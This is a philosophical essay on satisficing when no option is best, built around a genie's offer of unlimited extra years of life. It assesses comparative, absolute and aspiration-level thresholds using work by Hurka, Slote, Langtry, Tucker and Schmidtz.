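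The lack of a stopping point also makes it hard to say how much the offer is worth. In a follow-up, Leong considers a player who always names the same enormous number. She would refuse to pay more than that number to play, even though she could pay the higher price and then name a number large enough to cover it. A player who adds the price to her usual number would pay any price. A larger number would be better for either player, but that ranking doesn't settle what she should pay, because that depends on the number she will actually name.

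The ranking still has some use. If the person with the lifespan offer has written down five numbers, it gives her a reason to choose the largest. If she is about to say 10 because it was the first number that came to mind, it gives her a good reason to say something higher. But it gives her the same kind of reason to raise any number she thinks of, so she will need some other reason to stop.

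## Why do thresholds measured against the best option fail?

The person with the lifespan offer would have a reason to stop if her number were close enough to the best one. Hurka (2014) calls this idea comparative satisficing in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*.

Philosophers measure closeness to the best option in several ways. One is a rule from Ben Bradley, a critic of satisficing, which Rogers (2010) restates in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*. The rule fixes a number *m* greater than zero, and an act is right if and only if its utility plus *m* is at least the utility of a best alternative. Suppose the lifespan offer is capped at 100 years and every year counts the same. With a margin of five years, the person may name any number from 95 to 100.

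Vallentyne (2006), in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, mentions two other standards without endorsing either. One requires an act to produce at least 80 percent of the greatest value available, and the other requires it to be at least as valuable as 80 percent of the available acts. With the cap in place, the person meets either standard by naming any number from 80 to 100. Hurka describes a fraction rule that starts from the present situation and requires the agent to achieve some reasonable percentage of the largest improvement she could make.

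Without the cap, there is no best alternative for Bradley's rule to refer to, no greatest value to take 80 percent of, and no largest improvement. The standard based on 80 percent of the acts does not refer to a best act, but it needs a way to define 80 percent of an infinite list.

We can give Bradley's rule a definite meaning again by comparing an option with every alternative instead of with a best one, and calling it good enough if no alternative is better by more than *m*. The two versions agree whenever there is a best option. We can reword the fraction rule similarly, so that an option must be worth at least 80 percent as much as every alternative. Whether any option passes then depends on how the values rise.

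### Values with no ceiling

Suppose that *n* years are worth *n*. With a margin of five, 80 years is not good enough because 86 is better by six, and a billion is not good enough because a billion and six is available. A wider margin doesn't help, because for any margin *m*, the option *n* + *m* + 1 beats *n* by more than *m*.

Requiring an option to be worth at least a fixed fraction of every alternative fails too. If the fraction is 95 percent, no number *n* passes, because *n* is worth only half as much as 2*n*. For a lower fraction *p*, any alternative larger than *n*/*p* rules out *n*. So the reworded rules permit no option, however large the margin or small the fraction.

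In the lifespan offer, an 80 percent standard permits no number at all, just like the strict form of maximizing. This is awkward for satisficers because they usually want to permit more than maximizers do. One of Vallentyne's objections to maximizing is that it leaves people too little freedom to choose among permissible acts.

When the values have no ceiling, one can't get close to a solution, because no matter how high one goes, one is still infinitely far away. A reader of the forum post *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* made this point about a similar offer, replying to another reader who had written that such problems have no solution but one can get arbitrarily close.

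Another reader suggested choosing the number by chance. The person writes a 1, then tosses a coin repeatedly, adding a zero for each head and stopping at the first tail. She names 1 with probability 1/2, 10 with probability 1/4, 100 with probability 1/8, and so on, so the expected value of her number is infinite. The original poster pointed out that there is still no best plan, because adding 1 to every result gives a better one. A fraction rule is also useless for comparing such plans, because 95 percent of infinity is still infinity, and even a plan whose prizes are all a tenth as large has an infinite expected value.

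### Getting close to a ceiling

Comparative rules work better if *n* years are worth *n*/(*n*+1), because the values then have a supremum of 1 from which we can measure the threshold. To get at least 95 percent of the supremum, the person must name 19 or more years, since *n*/(*n*+1) must be at least 0.95. To come within 0.01 of it, she must name 99 or more, since 1/(*n*+1) must be at most 0.01.

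An option whose value lies within a stated margin ε of the supremum is *near-optimal*, or *ε-optimal*. When the supremum is finite, there is always such an option for any ε greater than zero, however small. If there were none, every option would be worth less than the supremum minus ε. That smaller number would then be a ceiling too, but the supremum is by definition the lowest ceiling. (Researchers who study planning algorithms rely on the same fact when no policy is optimal.)

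In one example from the *Naturalism* post, a person names any real number *r* greater than zero and receives 1 − *r* units of utility. No answer is best, because *r*/2 always beats *r*. One reader would name one divided by an absurdly large number, take practically the whole unit and "move on with my life". That seems sensible, because the most he could still gain is too small to matter if a whole unit is an ordinary amount of good.

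A chooser should aim near the ceiling without trying to follow the list of options to its end. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a gambler named Ivan who tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers an endless list of bets on when this will happen. Bet 1 pays $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1. Bet 2 loses $4 if it comes on toss 1 and pays $9 if it comes on toss 2. Bet 3 loses $10 if it comes on toss 2 and pays $21 if it comes on toss 3. In later bets, each loss and each gain is slightly more than double the one before.

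The expected values of the bets are $1.50, $0.25, $0.125 and so on, halving from the second bet onward. The first *n* bets together are worth 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars on average, and the supremum for finite collections is $2. Someone who takes the first seven comes within a cent of it. But someone who takes every bet is certain to lose a dollar, because any win on one bet is followed by a loss one dollar larger on the next. The same kind of drop occurs with EverBetter Wine, and *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) calls it "discontinuity at infinity".

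### How the answer depends on the scale

The 95 percent threshold can also change which options it permits when nothing about the person or her options has changed. Suppose we add 9 to the value of every option, so that *n* years are worth 9 + *n*/(*n*+1). Her preferences stay the same, including her preferences between gambles. But the ceiling is now 10, and 95 percent of it is 9.5, which she gets by naming 1. The threshold used to require at least 19 years and now permits a single year.

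| Value of *n* years | Supremum | Smallest *n* worth 95% of the supremum | Smallest *n* within 0.01 of the supremum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*/(*n*+1) | 1 | 19 | 99 |
| 9 + *n*/(*n*+1) | 10 | 1 | 99 |
| *n*/(*n*+1) − 1 | 0 | none | 99 |
| 100*n*/(*n*+1) | 100 | 19 | 9,999 |

A threshold set at a fraction of the best option's value depends on where the scale has its zero, and one set a fixed margin below the best depends on the size of the scale's unit. If the best option is worth −10, for example, a threshold of 95 percent of its value is −9.5, which even the best option doesn't meet.

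Hurka's percentage of the largest improvement avoids these problems. Suppose turning the offer down gives the person a value of 0. Adding 9 to everything raises that value to 9 too, so reaching the ceiling, if she could, would still be an improvement of 1. To get 95 percent of that improvement, she must still name at least 19. Multiplying every value by 100 also makes no difference, because it multiplies the improvements and the threshold equally.

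But this version makes the answer depend on where the person starts. If her life without the offer is worth 0.9 on the original scale, she can gain only 0.1. Gaining 95 percent of that takes her to 0.995, so she must name at least 199. Someone who starts with less may settle for less from the same list. Hurka himself rejects the rule for values such as pleasure and freedom from pain. If someone is in intense pain and you could relieve all of it without giving anything up, the rule lets you stop after relieving a reasonable percentage, which he finds unacceptable.

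All of this assumes that the values have a ceiling. The person can't tell from her ranking whether they do, because *n* and *n*/(*n*+1) rank the options identically. A margin of 0.01 permits nothing if the values are *n*, but permits every number from 99 up if they are *n*/(*n*+1). So if she knows only that more years are better, she doesn't know whether any number is close enough.

Her attitudes to risk might show which numbers she should use. In expected utility theory, the numbers represent her preferences correctly only if she ranks gambles by their expected value. We could ask whether she would give up one certain extra year for a 50 percent chance of *n* extra years and otherwise none. If *n* years are worth *n*, she should accept whenever *n* is more than two. If they are worth *n*/(*n*+1), which is always less than 1, the certain year is worth 0.5 and the gamble is worth less than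 0.5, so she should refuse however large *n* is.

A reader of the *Naturalism* post proposed a scale on which one day of life is worth 1, two days 1.5, three days 1.75, and immortality 2. Someone else noticed that on this scale, an even chance of one day or three is worth 1.375, which is less than the 1.5 for a certain two days. If every day counted the same, the two would be equal. So we can't put a ceiling on the value of a person's options just by relabeling them, because the new values imply different preferences.

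Her attitudes to risk still don't fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale, since adding 9 to every utility or multiplying them all by 100 never changes how she ranks gambles. These attitudes may also differ from her view of how good the years are. She could think her eightieth extra year would be as good as her eighth, yet dislike gambling with years. The goodness of her options would then have no ceiling, but the utilities that represent her choices between gambles might have one. A comparative satisficer has to say which of these scales the threshold uses.

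### Must rational utility have a bound?

If every rational person's utilities had an upper bound, there would always be near-optimal options. Some philosophers have a separate reason to want such a bound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a game in which a player wins $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payout, which is therefore infinite. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount should apparently pay any finite fee to play once. For someone with bounded utility, the game's expected utility is finite, so she can reasonably refuse a high fee.

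Arntzenius and colleagues are reluctant to require that utilities be bounded. They imagine that for any probability *p* above zero, however small, Methuselah, the long-lived biblical figure, prefers a chance *p* of enough extra years to a guaranteed dollar. This seems coherent, but it implies that his utilities have no upper bound. If he prefers the gamble, *p* times the utility of the years must exceed the utility of the dollar, so the years must be worth more than 1/*p* times as much as the dollar, and 1/*p* grows without limit as *p* shrinks.

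The example sounds harmless partly because Methuselah gives up only a dollar. On the same scale, he should also give up a guaranteed thousand years for a one in a trillion chance of a sufficiently long life, with no extra years if he loses. People who find that irrational have a reason to favor a bound. But one could also think that Methuselah is unusually fond of long shots and has made no mistake.

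Even a correct bound on utility doesn't guarantee a best option. A reader of the *Naturalism* post described a choice in which someone names a number *n* and goes to Hell with probability 1/*n* and to Heaven otherwise. Her utilities are bounded because there are only two possible outcomes, but no number is best because a larger one always gives her a better chance of Heaven. Another reader answered that an agent with finitely many levels of utility would eventually stop caring about such small differences in probability. The reply was that this requires finitely many levels of *expected* utility, which violates the standard axioms of expected utility theory. An agent who satisfies those axioms and prefers Heaven to Hell must prefer any increase in her chance of Heaven.

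A related puzzle shows when limiting the value of the prize produces a best option. Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) retells a problem that Edward Gracely published in 1988. Ms. C is in hell, and each day she waits improves her chance of getting out. At one point another day would add only about 0.000007, but if release brings infinite joy, even this increase outweighs a day of torment. Suppose instead that release is worth only as much as avoiding a million days of torment, and that her chance on day *n* is *n*/(*n*+1). Another day is then worth waiting for only if it raises her chance by more than one in a million, so she should make her attempt on day 999. She has a best option because each extra day brings more torment and a smaller improvement in her chance. In the version where someone names a number, there is no best option because naming a larger number has no drawback.

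### Being among the top options

A threshold based on rank, such as Vallentyne's 80 percent of the available acts, uses only the order of the options, so it avoids the questions about zeros, units and ceilings. But it fails whether or not the values have a ceiling, because each option has finitely many options below it and infinitely many above. Eighty years is at least as good as 80 percent of the first hundred options, but only 8 percent of the first thousand and 0.008 percent of the first million. The share shrinks toward zero for every number the person could name, so no option is better than even 1 percent of the whole list.

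We could give the options different weights that add up to 1. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first four add up to 15/16, so naming 4 is at least as good as more than 90 percent of the options by weight. If the *n*th weight is 1/(*n*(*n*+1)), the first *n* add up to *n*/(*n*+1), and the person must name at least 9 to reach 90 percent. Other weights would give other answers, and nothing in the offer favors one set over another.

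Ordinary probabilities can't give every whole number the same weight, though equal weights might seem fairer. The weights must add up to 1, but infinitely many equal positive weights add up to more than 1, and zero weights add up to zero. To get around this, Arntzenius and colleagues discuss giving every whole number the same infinitesimal weight, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. However, finitely many infinitesimals add up to an infinitesimal, so eighty years would be better than only an infinitesimal share of the options, and so would a billion years.

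One could weight each number by how likely people are to name it. (Quantilizers, a proposed design for artificial agents, use a roughly similar weighted rank.) But if most people named small numbers, perhaps because they didn't take the offer seriously, a modest answer would count as good enough. Their lack of ambition doesn't seem relevant to what should be good enough for her.

Some infinite choices have more natural weights. If someone may pour any amount of wine short of a full liter, we can weight the amounts evenly, so anything above 0.9 liters is in the top tenth. Even with a finite list, the result depends on how we count options. Suppose the lifespan offer is capped at 100 years, and the person can also refuse it in any of 400 languages. The refusals are all equally good, so each is at least as good as 80 percent of her 500 options. Vallentyne's example of a rank standard would therefore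 permit her to refuse.

### Comparisons that still work

One reader of the *Naturalism* post compared life to an infinitely tall drinking glass, which we can describe either as always mostly empty or as able to hold a lot of water. A comparative threshold measures the empty part, which stays infinite however much water we add. But the water has a definite height, which we can compare with the height in another glass or with no water at all.

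Particular options can be compared in the same way whether or not a best one exists. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that taking finitely many of Ivan's bets is better than taking none, and that taking none is better than taking them all. They can't rank every collection, however. The odd-numbered bets together have no well-defined expected value, because the sum keeps rising and falling without settling. They don't see this as a problem, since we have no intuitive verdict about such cases either.

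A moral theory can also measure options against a starting point that exists. In *Progressive Consequentialism*, Jamieson and Elliot (2009) propose that people must make the world better but need not make it as good as possible. Naming any number in the lifespan offer meets this standard, because the person gains good years and nobody else loses anything. This holds on every scale in the table above, whether or not the offer has a cap. But one year meets the standard just as a thousand does, so a satisficer who objects to stopping at one year will have to require more than an improvement.

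## Can a fixed level of goodness settle what is permitted?

A satisficer can require more than an improvement by fixing a level of goodness in advance. Rogers restates a simple rule of this kind from Bradley. There is an absolute threshold, a number *k*, such that an act is right if and only if its utility is at least *k* or it maximizes utility.

The maximizing clause matters only when no option reaches the level. Suppose *k* is the value of eighty good years, but the genie will grant at most fifty. The person must then name fifty, because that maximizes utility. If the genie will grant up to a hundred, she may name any number from eighty to a hundred. The maximizing clause adds nothing in this case because the best option already reaches the level.

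Without a cap, no number maximizes utility, so the maximizing clause permits nothing. The person may then name a number if and only if its utility is at least *k*. If *n* years are worth *n*, some numbers always meet this condition. For example, if *k* is a billion, the person may name any number that is at least a billion. If *n* years are worth *n*/(*n*+1), the rule permits something only when *k* is below 1.

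| Level *k* | Permitted numbers if *n* years are worth *n* | Permitted numbers if *n* years are worth *n*/(*n*+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| 0.95 | 1 or more | 19 or more |
| 0.99 | 1 or more | 99 or more |
| 1 | 1 or more | none |
| 80 | 80 or more | none |

The two valuations use different scales, so 0.95 stands for a different life on each. A satisficer can avoid this problem by describing the level with an example, such as "at least as good as eighty good years". The rule then permits exactly the numbers from 80 up on both valuations, because both put the numbers in the same order. It doesn't depend on a ceiling, a zero point or a unit, all of which caused trouble for thresholds measured against the best option.

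Hurka points out that absolute and comparative satisficing agree about some ordinary cases, such as when things are well below the level and the agent can bring them only somewhat above it. They disagree about nearly every option in the lifespan offer with unbounded values, because an absolute threshold permits all but finitely many numbers and a comparative one permits none.

### Pollock's wine and Slote's fountain

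Pollock thought that the owner of EverBetter Wine may rationally drink it on any day when it is good enough, as Kraay reports in *Can God Satisfice?* (2013). Suppose she picks the day in advance and the wine is worth *n* on day *n*. The absolute rule lets her pick day *k* or any later day, however late, but it rules out her worst plan, which is to keep the bottle forever and get nothing.

In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), Slote imagines a fountain of youth whose rays give life and happiness. The closer a person stands, the more she gains, and no position is the closest. Suppose that standing *d* meters away is worth 1/(1+*d*). If the level is 0.5, the absolute rule permits her to stand anywhere within one meter of the fountain. If the level is 0.8, she must stand within 25 centimeters.

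Slote holds that some distances are rationally permissible even though the person could have stood closer. According to Kraay, Slote rejects the assumption that knowingly passing up something better is always irrational, because that assumption would rule out rational supererogation. In ethics, supererogation is doing more good than duty requires, and Slote thinks a person can similarly choose better than rationality requires. He calls the difference a "gap between rationality and ideal rationality".

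In most choices an agent can close this gap by taking the best option, but at the fountain nobody can. If a choice had to be ideally rational to avoid being irrational, every position would be irrational, even one very close to the water. Slote's distinction avoids this result, but it doesn't tell us how large the circle should be. It also fits the fountain less well than it fits heroism. Someone who runs into a burning building does more than duty requires partly because she risks her life. Standing closer to the fountain requires no sacrifice, so it is less clear why rationality wouldn't require it. Tucker similarly argues about supererogation in general that even if people may sometimes take less than the best, they may still need a countervailing consideration to do so.

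Slote's *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985) gives an earlier example that relies less on theory. A fairy-tale hero has one wish and asks for a pot of gold, or for enough money to keep his family comfortable. He could have asked for more, but we don't usually think him irrational, and fairy tales generally contain no criticism of him either, though they are full of moralizing about human folly. Slote concedes that some of these wishers may be afraid of offending whoever grants the wish, or of being corrupted by wealth, in which case they are seeking what is best for themselves. But he sees no reason to assume that every modest wisher has such a motive.

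Slote adds that a wisher can hardly name the optimal sum if she doesn't know how much good each further sum would do her. He concludes that people who can wish for anything have to satisfice, unless they may wish explicitly for their own greatest future well-being. Even that wish would fail in the lifespan offer, since there is no greatest well-being for the genie to grant.

Slote also goes further than the economists, claiming that one may knowingly turn down a better option for one that is good enough. He quotes Simon's remark that a firm with several alternatives at or above its aspiration level will choose the best of those it knows about. Someone who followed this policy in the lifespan offer would discard the numbers below her level and then look for the best of the rest. There is no best, so she needs Slote's stronger claim.

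Sorensen rejects Pollock's verdict. In *Originless Sin: A Rational Dilemma for Satisficers* (2006), he writes of the wine that "reason declares there is no permissible alternative", as quoted by Kraay. The philosopher David Schmidtz's position is less clear. Kraay expects him to agree with Sorensen, because Schmidtz thinks a choice is rational only if the agent sees no clearly better reasons for an alternative, but Tucker lists Schmidtz with Pollock and Slote.

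### Langtry's argument against condemning every choice

The best-developed argument against Sorensen's verdict comes from the philosophy of religion. William Rowe argued that if God could always create a better world, then no all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being exists, because whichever world such a being created, there could have been a morally better being. Langtry (2006), in *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds*, replies that an agent choosing from an endless series of better worlds should satisfice.

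Langtry's later book *God, the Best, and Evil* (2008) applies the same idea to people. In his version of the lifespan offer, a powerful being offers to prolong your life by a finite number of good days, rather than years. Kraay quotes Langtry's main argument, which concerns agents who must choose from an infinite series of good and increasingly better outcomes. Langtry argues that a correct moral theory should recommend that they select a good outcome even though they could select a better one, so it should not also recommend against every one of the good outcomes. He argues similarly about rationality.

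A theory that told the person to name a good enough number, but also told her not to name 80, not to name 81 and so on, would give her advice she couldn't follow. So Langtry's inference is good if the theory recommends satisficing. Sorensen would deny that it should, because if every choice is irrational, a correct theory has no permissible choice to recommend. Langtry's starting point assumes that there is one. That assumption has some appeal, because the person has to answer the genie somehow and some answers are plainly wiser than others.

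Langtry also concludes that the theory should not imply that, whichever outcome the agent selects, selecting another would have been morally better. This conclusion is harder to accept, and a satisficer doesn't need it. Suppose you have better reason to choose A than B. The 2006 paper resists inferring either that you should choose A or that choosing A would be morally better or more rational. A satisficer who uses the absolute rule needs to resist only the first inference. They can grant that 81 is the more rational answer and still hold that 80 is permissible, as Slote's gap allows.

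Langtry argues, in part, that acting in the best way is different from performing the action with the best consequences. For example, someone may have a duty to bring about the worse of two outcomes. But in the lifespan offer, no duty or cost counts against choosing a larger number, so a satisficer needs another reason to separate the two. Tucker suggests one in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*. If you want your life to be as good as it can get and there is no limit to how good it can be, the best way to pursue this aim is to choose some very high degree of welfare, perhaps arbitrarily. A better option then need not be a more appropriate choice.

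Tucker's suggestion is plausible if the person is deciding between two enormous numbers that both give her nearly everything she could want, but not if she names 1, since naming a thousand would clearly have been more sensible. So the quality of her choice depends on the quality of her option, at least up to some point, and she can't tell from Tucker's suggestion where that point is.

Kraay doubts that any defense of human satisficing would apply to God, whom believers take to be unsurpassable. Even if satisficing is permissible, an agent who satisfices could be surpassed by one who does more than is required. The person with the lifespan offer doesn't claim to be unsurpassable, so she can accept that another agent could surpass her.

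### When no option is good enough

Suppose *n* years of life are worth *n*/(*n*+1), an endless life would be worth 1, and the person thinks that only an endless life is good enough. The genie won't grant one. No number of years reaches her level or maximizes utility, so the absolute rule makes every answer wrong. If we apply the rule to rationality, she is in a rational dilemma again, even though she is a satisficer.

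The dilemma also depends, strangely, on whether the genie sets a cap. If he will grant up to 100 years, the maximizing clause permits her to name 100. If he removes the cap, she loses no options and gains only better ones, yet every choice, including 100, becomes wrong.

The level need not be so ambitious. Suppose someone in constant pain can name any positive whole number *n*, which reduces the intensity of her pain from 10 to 8 + 1/*n*. If a bearable life requires an intensity below 5, no number she can name is good enough. The maximizing clause is supposed to require people to do the best they can in bad situations like this one, but she has no best option. The rule therefore forbids naming a million just as it forbids refusing to answer.

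Kraay describes a similar case in Peter van Inwagen's work on the problem of evil. Van Inwagen supposes that God needs to allow some evil for his purposes, but that for any amount that would do, some smaller amount would do equally well. A critic who insists that God allow no more evil than he needs is therefore setting a standard that no amount can meet. Van Inwagen concludes that God has to draw a line somewhere and that its exact position is arbitrary. In effect, he replaces the unreachable standard with a lower one.

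A satisficer who doesn't want to lower the level can add a margin instead. When no option reaches *k*, she could use a comparative threshold and accept any option within that margin of the supremum. Some option always meets this threshold, because every value is below *k* and so the supremum is finite. But she now has to choose a margin as well as a level.

An option needs to pass only one of these tests. Tucker mentions a hybrid view that requires an option to meet both an absolute threshold and a relative one, and says that Slote "has at least flirted" with it. When values are unbounded, no option meets the relative threshold, so the hybrid view would permit nothing.

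### Bradley's objection

Bradley objects that satisficing lets people do less good than they could for no reason. Rogers retells a case from Tim Mulgan that illustrates this. Mary is on a bridge beside a heavy sandbag, a light sandbag and an innocent bystander named Bob. A runaway trolley carrying ten passengers is heading for a cliff. She can stop it by throwing down the heavy sandbag, or by shooting Bob so that his body falls on the track. If saving the ten passengers by killing Bob reaches the fixed level of goodness, the absolute rule permits her to shoot him.

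Mary could have saved everyone, whereas the person with the lifespan offer forgoes a better outcome whatever she does, so she can't fairly be criticized merely because something better was available. But this doesn't excuse naming 80 when she could have named a thousand. The extra 920 years would have required no sacrifice, and she has no reason to do without them.

Some shortfalls are avoidable even when there is no best option. Suppose the genie also offers to cure a stranger's headache for free. Whatever number the person names, she can accept the cure as well. If she names 80 and declines the cure, she can defend the number by saying that any number would have left out some years, but she has no similar defense for leaving the stranger with a headache. Her refusal is gratuitous in Bradley's sense, because she has no reason for it. The absolute rule still permits it if eighty years for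 her and a headache for the stranger are together good enough. Bradley's objection therefore still fully applies to this refusal.

Rogers distinguishes preventing a better outcome from merely precluding it. Someone who watches the less enjoyable of two movies precludes a better evening, but she doesn't interfere with anything already under way. Naming 80 likewise precludes a longer life. Rogers doesn't think the distinction seriously affects his argument, and it doesn't help much here either, since picking the worse movie for no reason still seems foolish.

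Tucker replies to Bradley that the goodness of a good enough option is itself a reason to take it. Someone who chooses 9 million units of well-being over 9 million and one can cite the 9 million. Tucker's reply depends on the fact that a reason can either require a choice or merely justify it. If a reason requires a choice, choosing otherwise is inappropriate unless something counts on the other side. On the view Tucker sets out, the fact that another option is better requires us to take it if the first is not good enough, but only justifies taking it if the first is good enough.

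If this is right, the person who is about to name 80 may ignore her reason to say 81, and a premise of the argument for a rational dilemma is false. Tucker claims to have shown only that the view is coherent and that its critics haven't refuted it. The view doesn't depend on there being no best option. It would let her name 80 even if the genie offered only two choices, eighty years or a trillion.

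Someone who finds that unacceptable could adopt a narrower rule, which requires the best option when there is one and uses the fixed level only when there is none. Under this rule, Mary must throw the sandbag, and the person with the uncapped offer may still name 80. The rule would need a separate prohibition against declining to cure the headache. But if the genie capped the offer at a trillion years, the narrower rule would require the person to name a trillion, and lifting the cap would make 80 permissible again. Leong complained about a similar oddity, in which adding better options turns a foolish choice into a rational one. The original absolute rule avoids this oddity only by permitting 80 with or without the cap.

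Rogers tries to answer Bradley with a version of satisficing on which an agent may settle for less than the best only if maximizing would mean a significant sacrifice for her. Mary loses nothing by throwing the sandbag, so the exception doesn't cover her. But it doesn't cover the person with the lifespan offer either, since more years are better for her and choosing a larger number is never a sacrifice. She must therefore maximize, and because no number maximizes utility, every answer is wrong again.

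### Is the level arbitrary?

Every satisficer has to explain why they set the level where they do. In an ordinary choice, the best option gives some guidance. Settling for eighty years looks modest if the maximum was 85, but careless if it was a thousand. In the lifespan offer with unbounded values, there is no best option to compare with. If we delete the first eighty options, the rest still improve by one year at a time without end. So the list itself gives no reason to prefer a level of 80 to a level of 80 billion.

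The level therefore has to come from something other than the list of options. As Kraay describes their view, Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder think an objective threshold separates worlds worth creating from those that aren't, and that God can pick at random among the worlds above it. Langtry counts a world as good enough if it is not disappointing by the values that rank the worlds, and is also abundantly better than those that only just avoid being disappointing. Kraay finds this not very substantive, and it does leave open how good a world must be to avoid being disappointing. Tucker assumes, for the sake of argument, that an option is good enough if the agent flourishes in it. We can at least judge whether the agent flourishes without knowing what else the genie offers.

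None of these accounts has to justify an exact number. If a person needs roughly eighty good years to flourish, setting the level at 79 or 81 instead does little harm. But when every year counts the same, the difference between a level of 80 and one of 80 billion is enormous, and a satisficer can't dismiss it as mere imprecision.

A level based on flourishing may also be too easy to reach. If the person can already expect a long and good life, she reaches the level without the genie's help, so the absolute rule permits her to refuse the offer. Kraay notes that, similarly, God could have created nothing if a world without creatures were already good enough. Hurka, quoted by Rogers, thinks there is no moral demand to improve a situation that is already reasonably good. That is easier to accept when an improvement takes effort than when someone only has to say a number. A satisficer could rule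 out refusal by raising the level to a thousand years, but could then justify it by what people need to flourish only if the person had plans that would take that long.

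## Can the agent's own aims say how much is enough?

Suppose the person with the lifespan offer is a historian, and the book she wants to write will take about eighty good years. She has a reason to name at least eighty, whatever else the genie offers. Eighty is her *aspiration level*, the amount she aims at because of her own ends or expectations. Her neighbor wants only to see his newborn granddaughter grow up, so his aspiration level might be twenty. A fixed level of goodness doesn't depend on a person's aims. If a flourishing life takes eighty years, twenty are too few for the neighbor even if they are all he wants.

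An aspiration level can be extravagant. Schmidtz (1992) points out in *Rationality within Reason* that someone who seeks only a satisfactory outcome might take that to mean being a millionaire by thirty. He also observes that people tend to raise their standards as their expectations rise. A house hunter who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may decide he was too pessimistic, raise his aspiration and keep looking.

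House buyers can adjust their aspirations to what they find available because the market offers only so much. The genie will grant any number of years, so if the historian raises her aspiration whenever she learns that she could have more, she will never settle on a number. The expectations she had before she met him are a poor guide too, because she now knows they were mistaken. She would do better to consider what she wants the years for.

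Slote's fairy-tale hero wishes for enough money to keep his family comfortable, so his aim also determines how much is enough, given the size of his family and the price of bread. Any further money may be worthless to him, in which case every sufficient sum is a best option and he is maximizing. Or he may know that more money would make his life better and still not aim at it. The historian is like the hero in this second case, because we assume in the lifespan offer that more good years are better for her even after she has finished her book.

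### If more is better, why stop?

If the extra years would be better for the historian, whatever makes them better seems to be a reason to ask for them. Schmidtz notes that Philip Pettit made this point in his half of a 1984 symposium with Slote. Schmidtz illustrates it with a homeowner who receives two offers at once, for $200,000 and $210,000. Both are satisfactory, and he prefers the larger. He can't justify taking the smaller offer by saying that it is satisfactory, because the larger one is too.

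Slote answers that rational people don't always need a reason to choose one thing over another. A woman may grab a blouse from her closet without being able to say why she chose it over the similar ones beside it. Schmidtz agrees that she may be acting sensibly, but only because looking for a reason would waste time, for instance if she is late for a train. The historian doesn't have to look for a reason, because she already knows that 81 is better than 80.

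Pettit's objection applies to any number the historian names, so she can't avoid it by naming a larger one, as the house owner can by taking the larger offer. Still, the objection shows how little her aim explains. Her book gives her a reason to name 80 instead of 70, but not instead of 1,000, because either 80 or 1,000 would let her finish it.

Tucker discusses a related objection from James Dreier and others, who argue that people who settle for less when nothing counts against having more are failing to take the means to their own ends. This is true of someone whose ultimate aim is to make her life as good as she can. But Tucker replies that people can have other ultimate aims. Someone who ultimately wants at least a certain amount of well-being gets what she wants from an option with exactly that amount, and she isn't incoherent if she turns down more.

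### Aiming at enough and aiming at the most

Tucker's reply relies on a distinction between two kinds of people who knowingly take less than they could have. A *motivated submaximizer* aims at as much of some good as she can get but chooses a lesser option because of a competing consideration, such as someone's rights. A satisficer, in Tucker's strict sense, aims at some amount less than the most she can get and chooses a lesser option because she knows it gives her at least that amount.

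The satisficer must also want that amount purely for its own sake. Someone who accepts a good enough afternoon so that her whole life goes as well as possible is not satisficing. Someone who has learned to value having enough for its own sake is not satisficing either, if she developed the habit to get the most out of life. So the historian is a satisficer about her own well-being only if all she ultimately wants is a life good enough to include the finished book.

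Suppose it is, and suppose her sister gets the same offer and wants as many good years as possible. The table shows how their aims apply to different versions of the offer.

| Offer | Historian, who wants at least 80 years | Sister, who wants as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Capped at 50 | No number achieves her aim | Only 50 achieves her aim |
| Capped at 1,000 | Any number from 80 to 1,000 achieves it | Only 1,000 achieves it |
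| No cap | Any number from 80 up achieves it | No number achieves it |

If there is no cap and both sisters name 80, an observer can't tell their aims apart. But they would probably answer differently if the genie capped the offer at 1,000. The sister who wants as many as possible would name 1,000, while the historian might still name 80. Without a cap, the historian can still achieve her aim, but her sister can't get as many as possible because there is no largest number to name. That makes aspiration levels attractive in ever-better cases.

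### Is the lack of a best option a competing consideration?

Tucker claims that the lack of a best option can support motivated submaximization but not satisficing. The lack of a best option gives nobody a reason to want only eighty years. Even if it did, someone who wanted eighty years for that reason would not want them purely for their own sake.

This seems right about the historian, who already wanted to write her book when she met the genie. It is less clear that the lack of a best option makes her sister a motivated submaximizer. Tucker says a countervailing consideration must count against the better option, so it can't justify choosing that option. It must also be at least partly independent of the good that determines how the options rank. Suppose the sister had promised her nephew that he would inherit her house in eighty years. The promise would count against naming 81 but not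 80, and it would have nothing to do with how good another year would be for her.

The lack of a best option fails both tests because it supports a threshold of 81 as much as one of 80, and it depends only on how the options rank.

According to Tucker, if motivated submaximization is ever appropriate, then whether a choice is appropriate must also depend on something other than the amount of good in each option, such as rights or promises. But the amounts of good determine whether there is a best option. So if the sister may name 80 because there is no best number, the amounts of good are enough to explain why she may, and her case is a counterexample to Tucker's claim.

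Tucker could reply with a suggestion he makes at one point, that the lack of a best option might make it coherent to aim at the most and choose less, or might keep the incoherence from counting against the choice. The lack of a best option would then be more like an excuse than a competing consideration. The sister wanted as many years as possible, and no answer would have achieved that, so we shouldn't blame her for failing. But her excuse would be just as good if she had named one year.

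### Stopping for the sake of other goals

Schmidtz looks to the rest of the agent's life for a reason to stop. People pursue some goals for the sake of broader ones. A man might want better clothes to get a promotion, and want the promotion because he cares about his career. Schmidtz calls the best outcome for one part of life a *local optimum* and the best outcome for life as a whole a *global optimum*. Someone who insisted on finding the best possible house would have little time left for anything else, so her life would probably go better if she satisficed.

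Schmidtz argues that satisficing in one part of life can be justified only by its benefit to life as a whole. In his view, no rational goal competes with making the whole go as well as possible.

This gives the historian little reason to stop at 80. Naming a larger number takes no more effort and would leave her more time for her other goals. If she can complete all her present goals in 80 years, Schmidtz can explain why she should stop working on each one when she has done enough, but not why she should turn down the years in which she might take up new ones.

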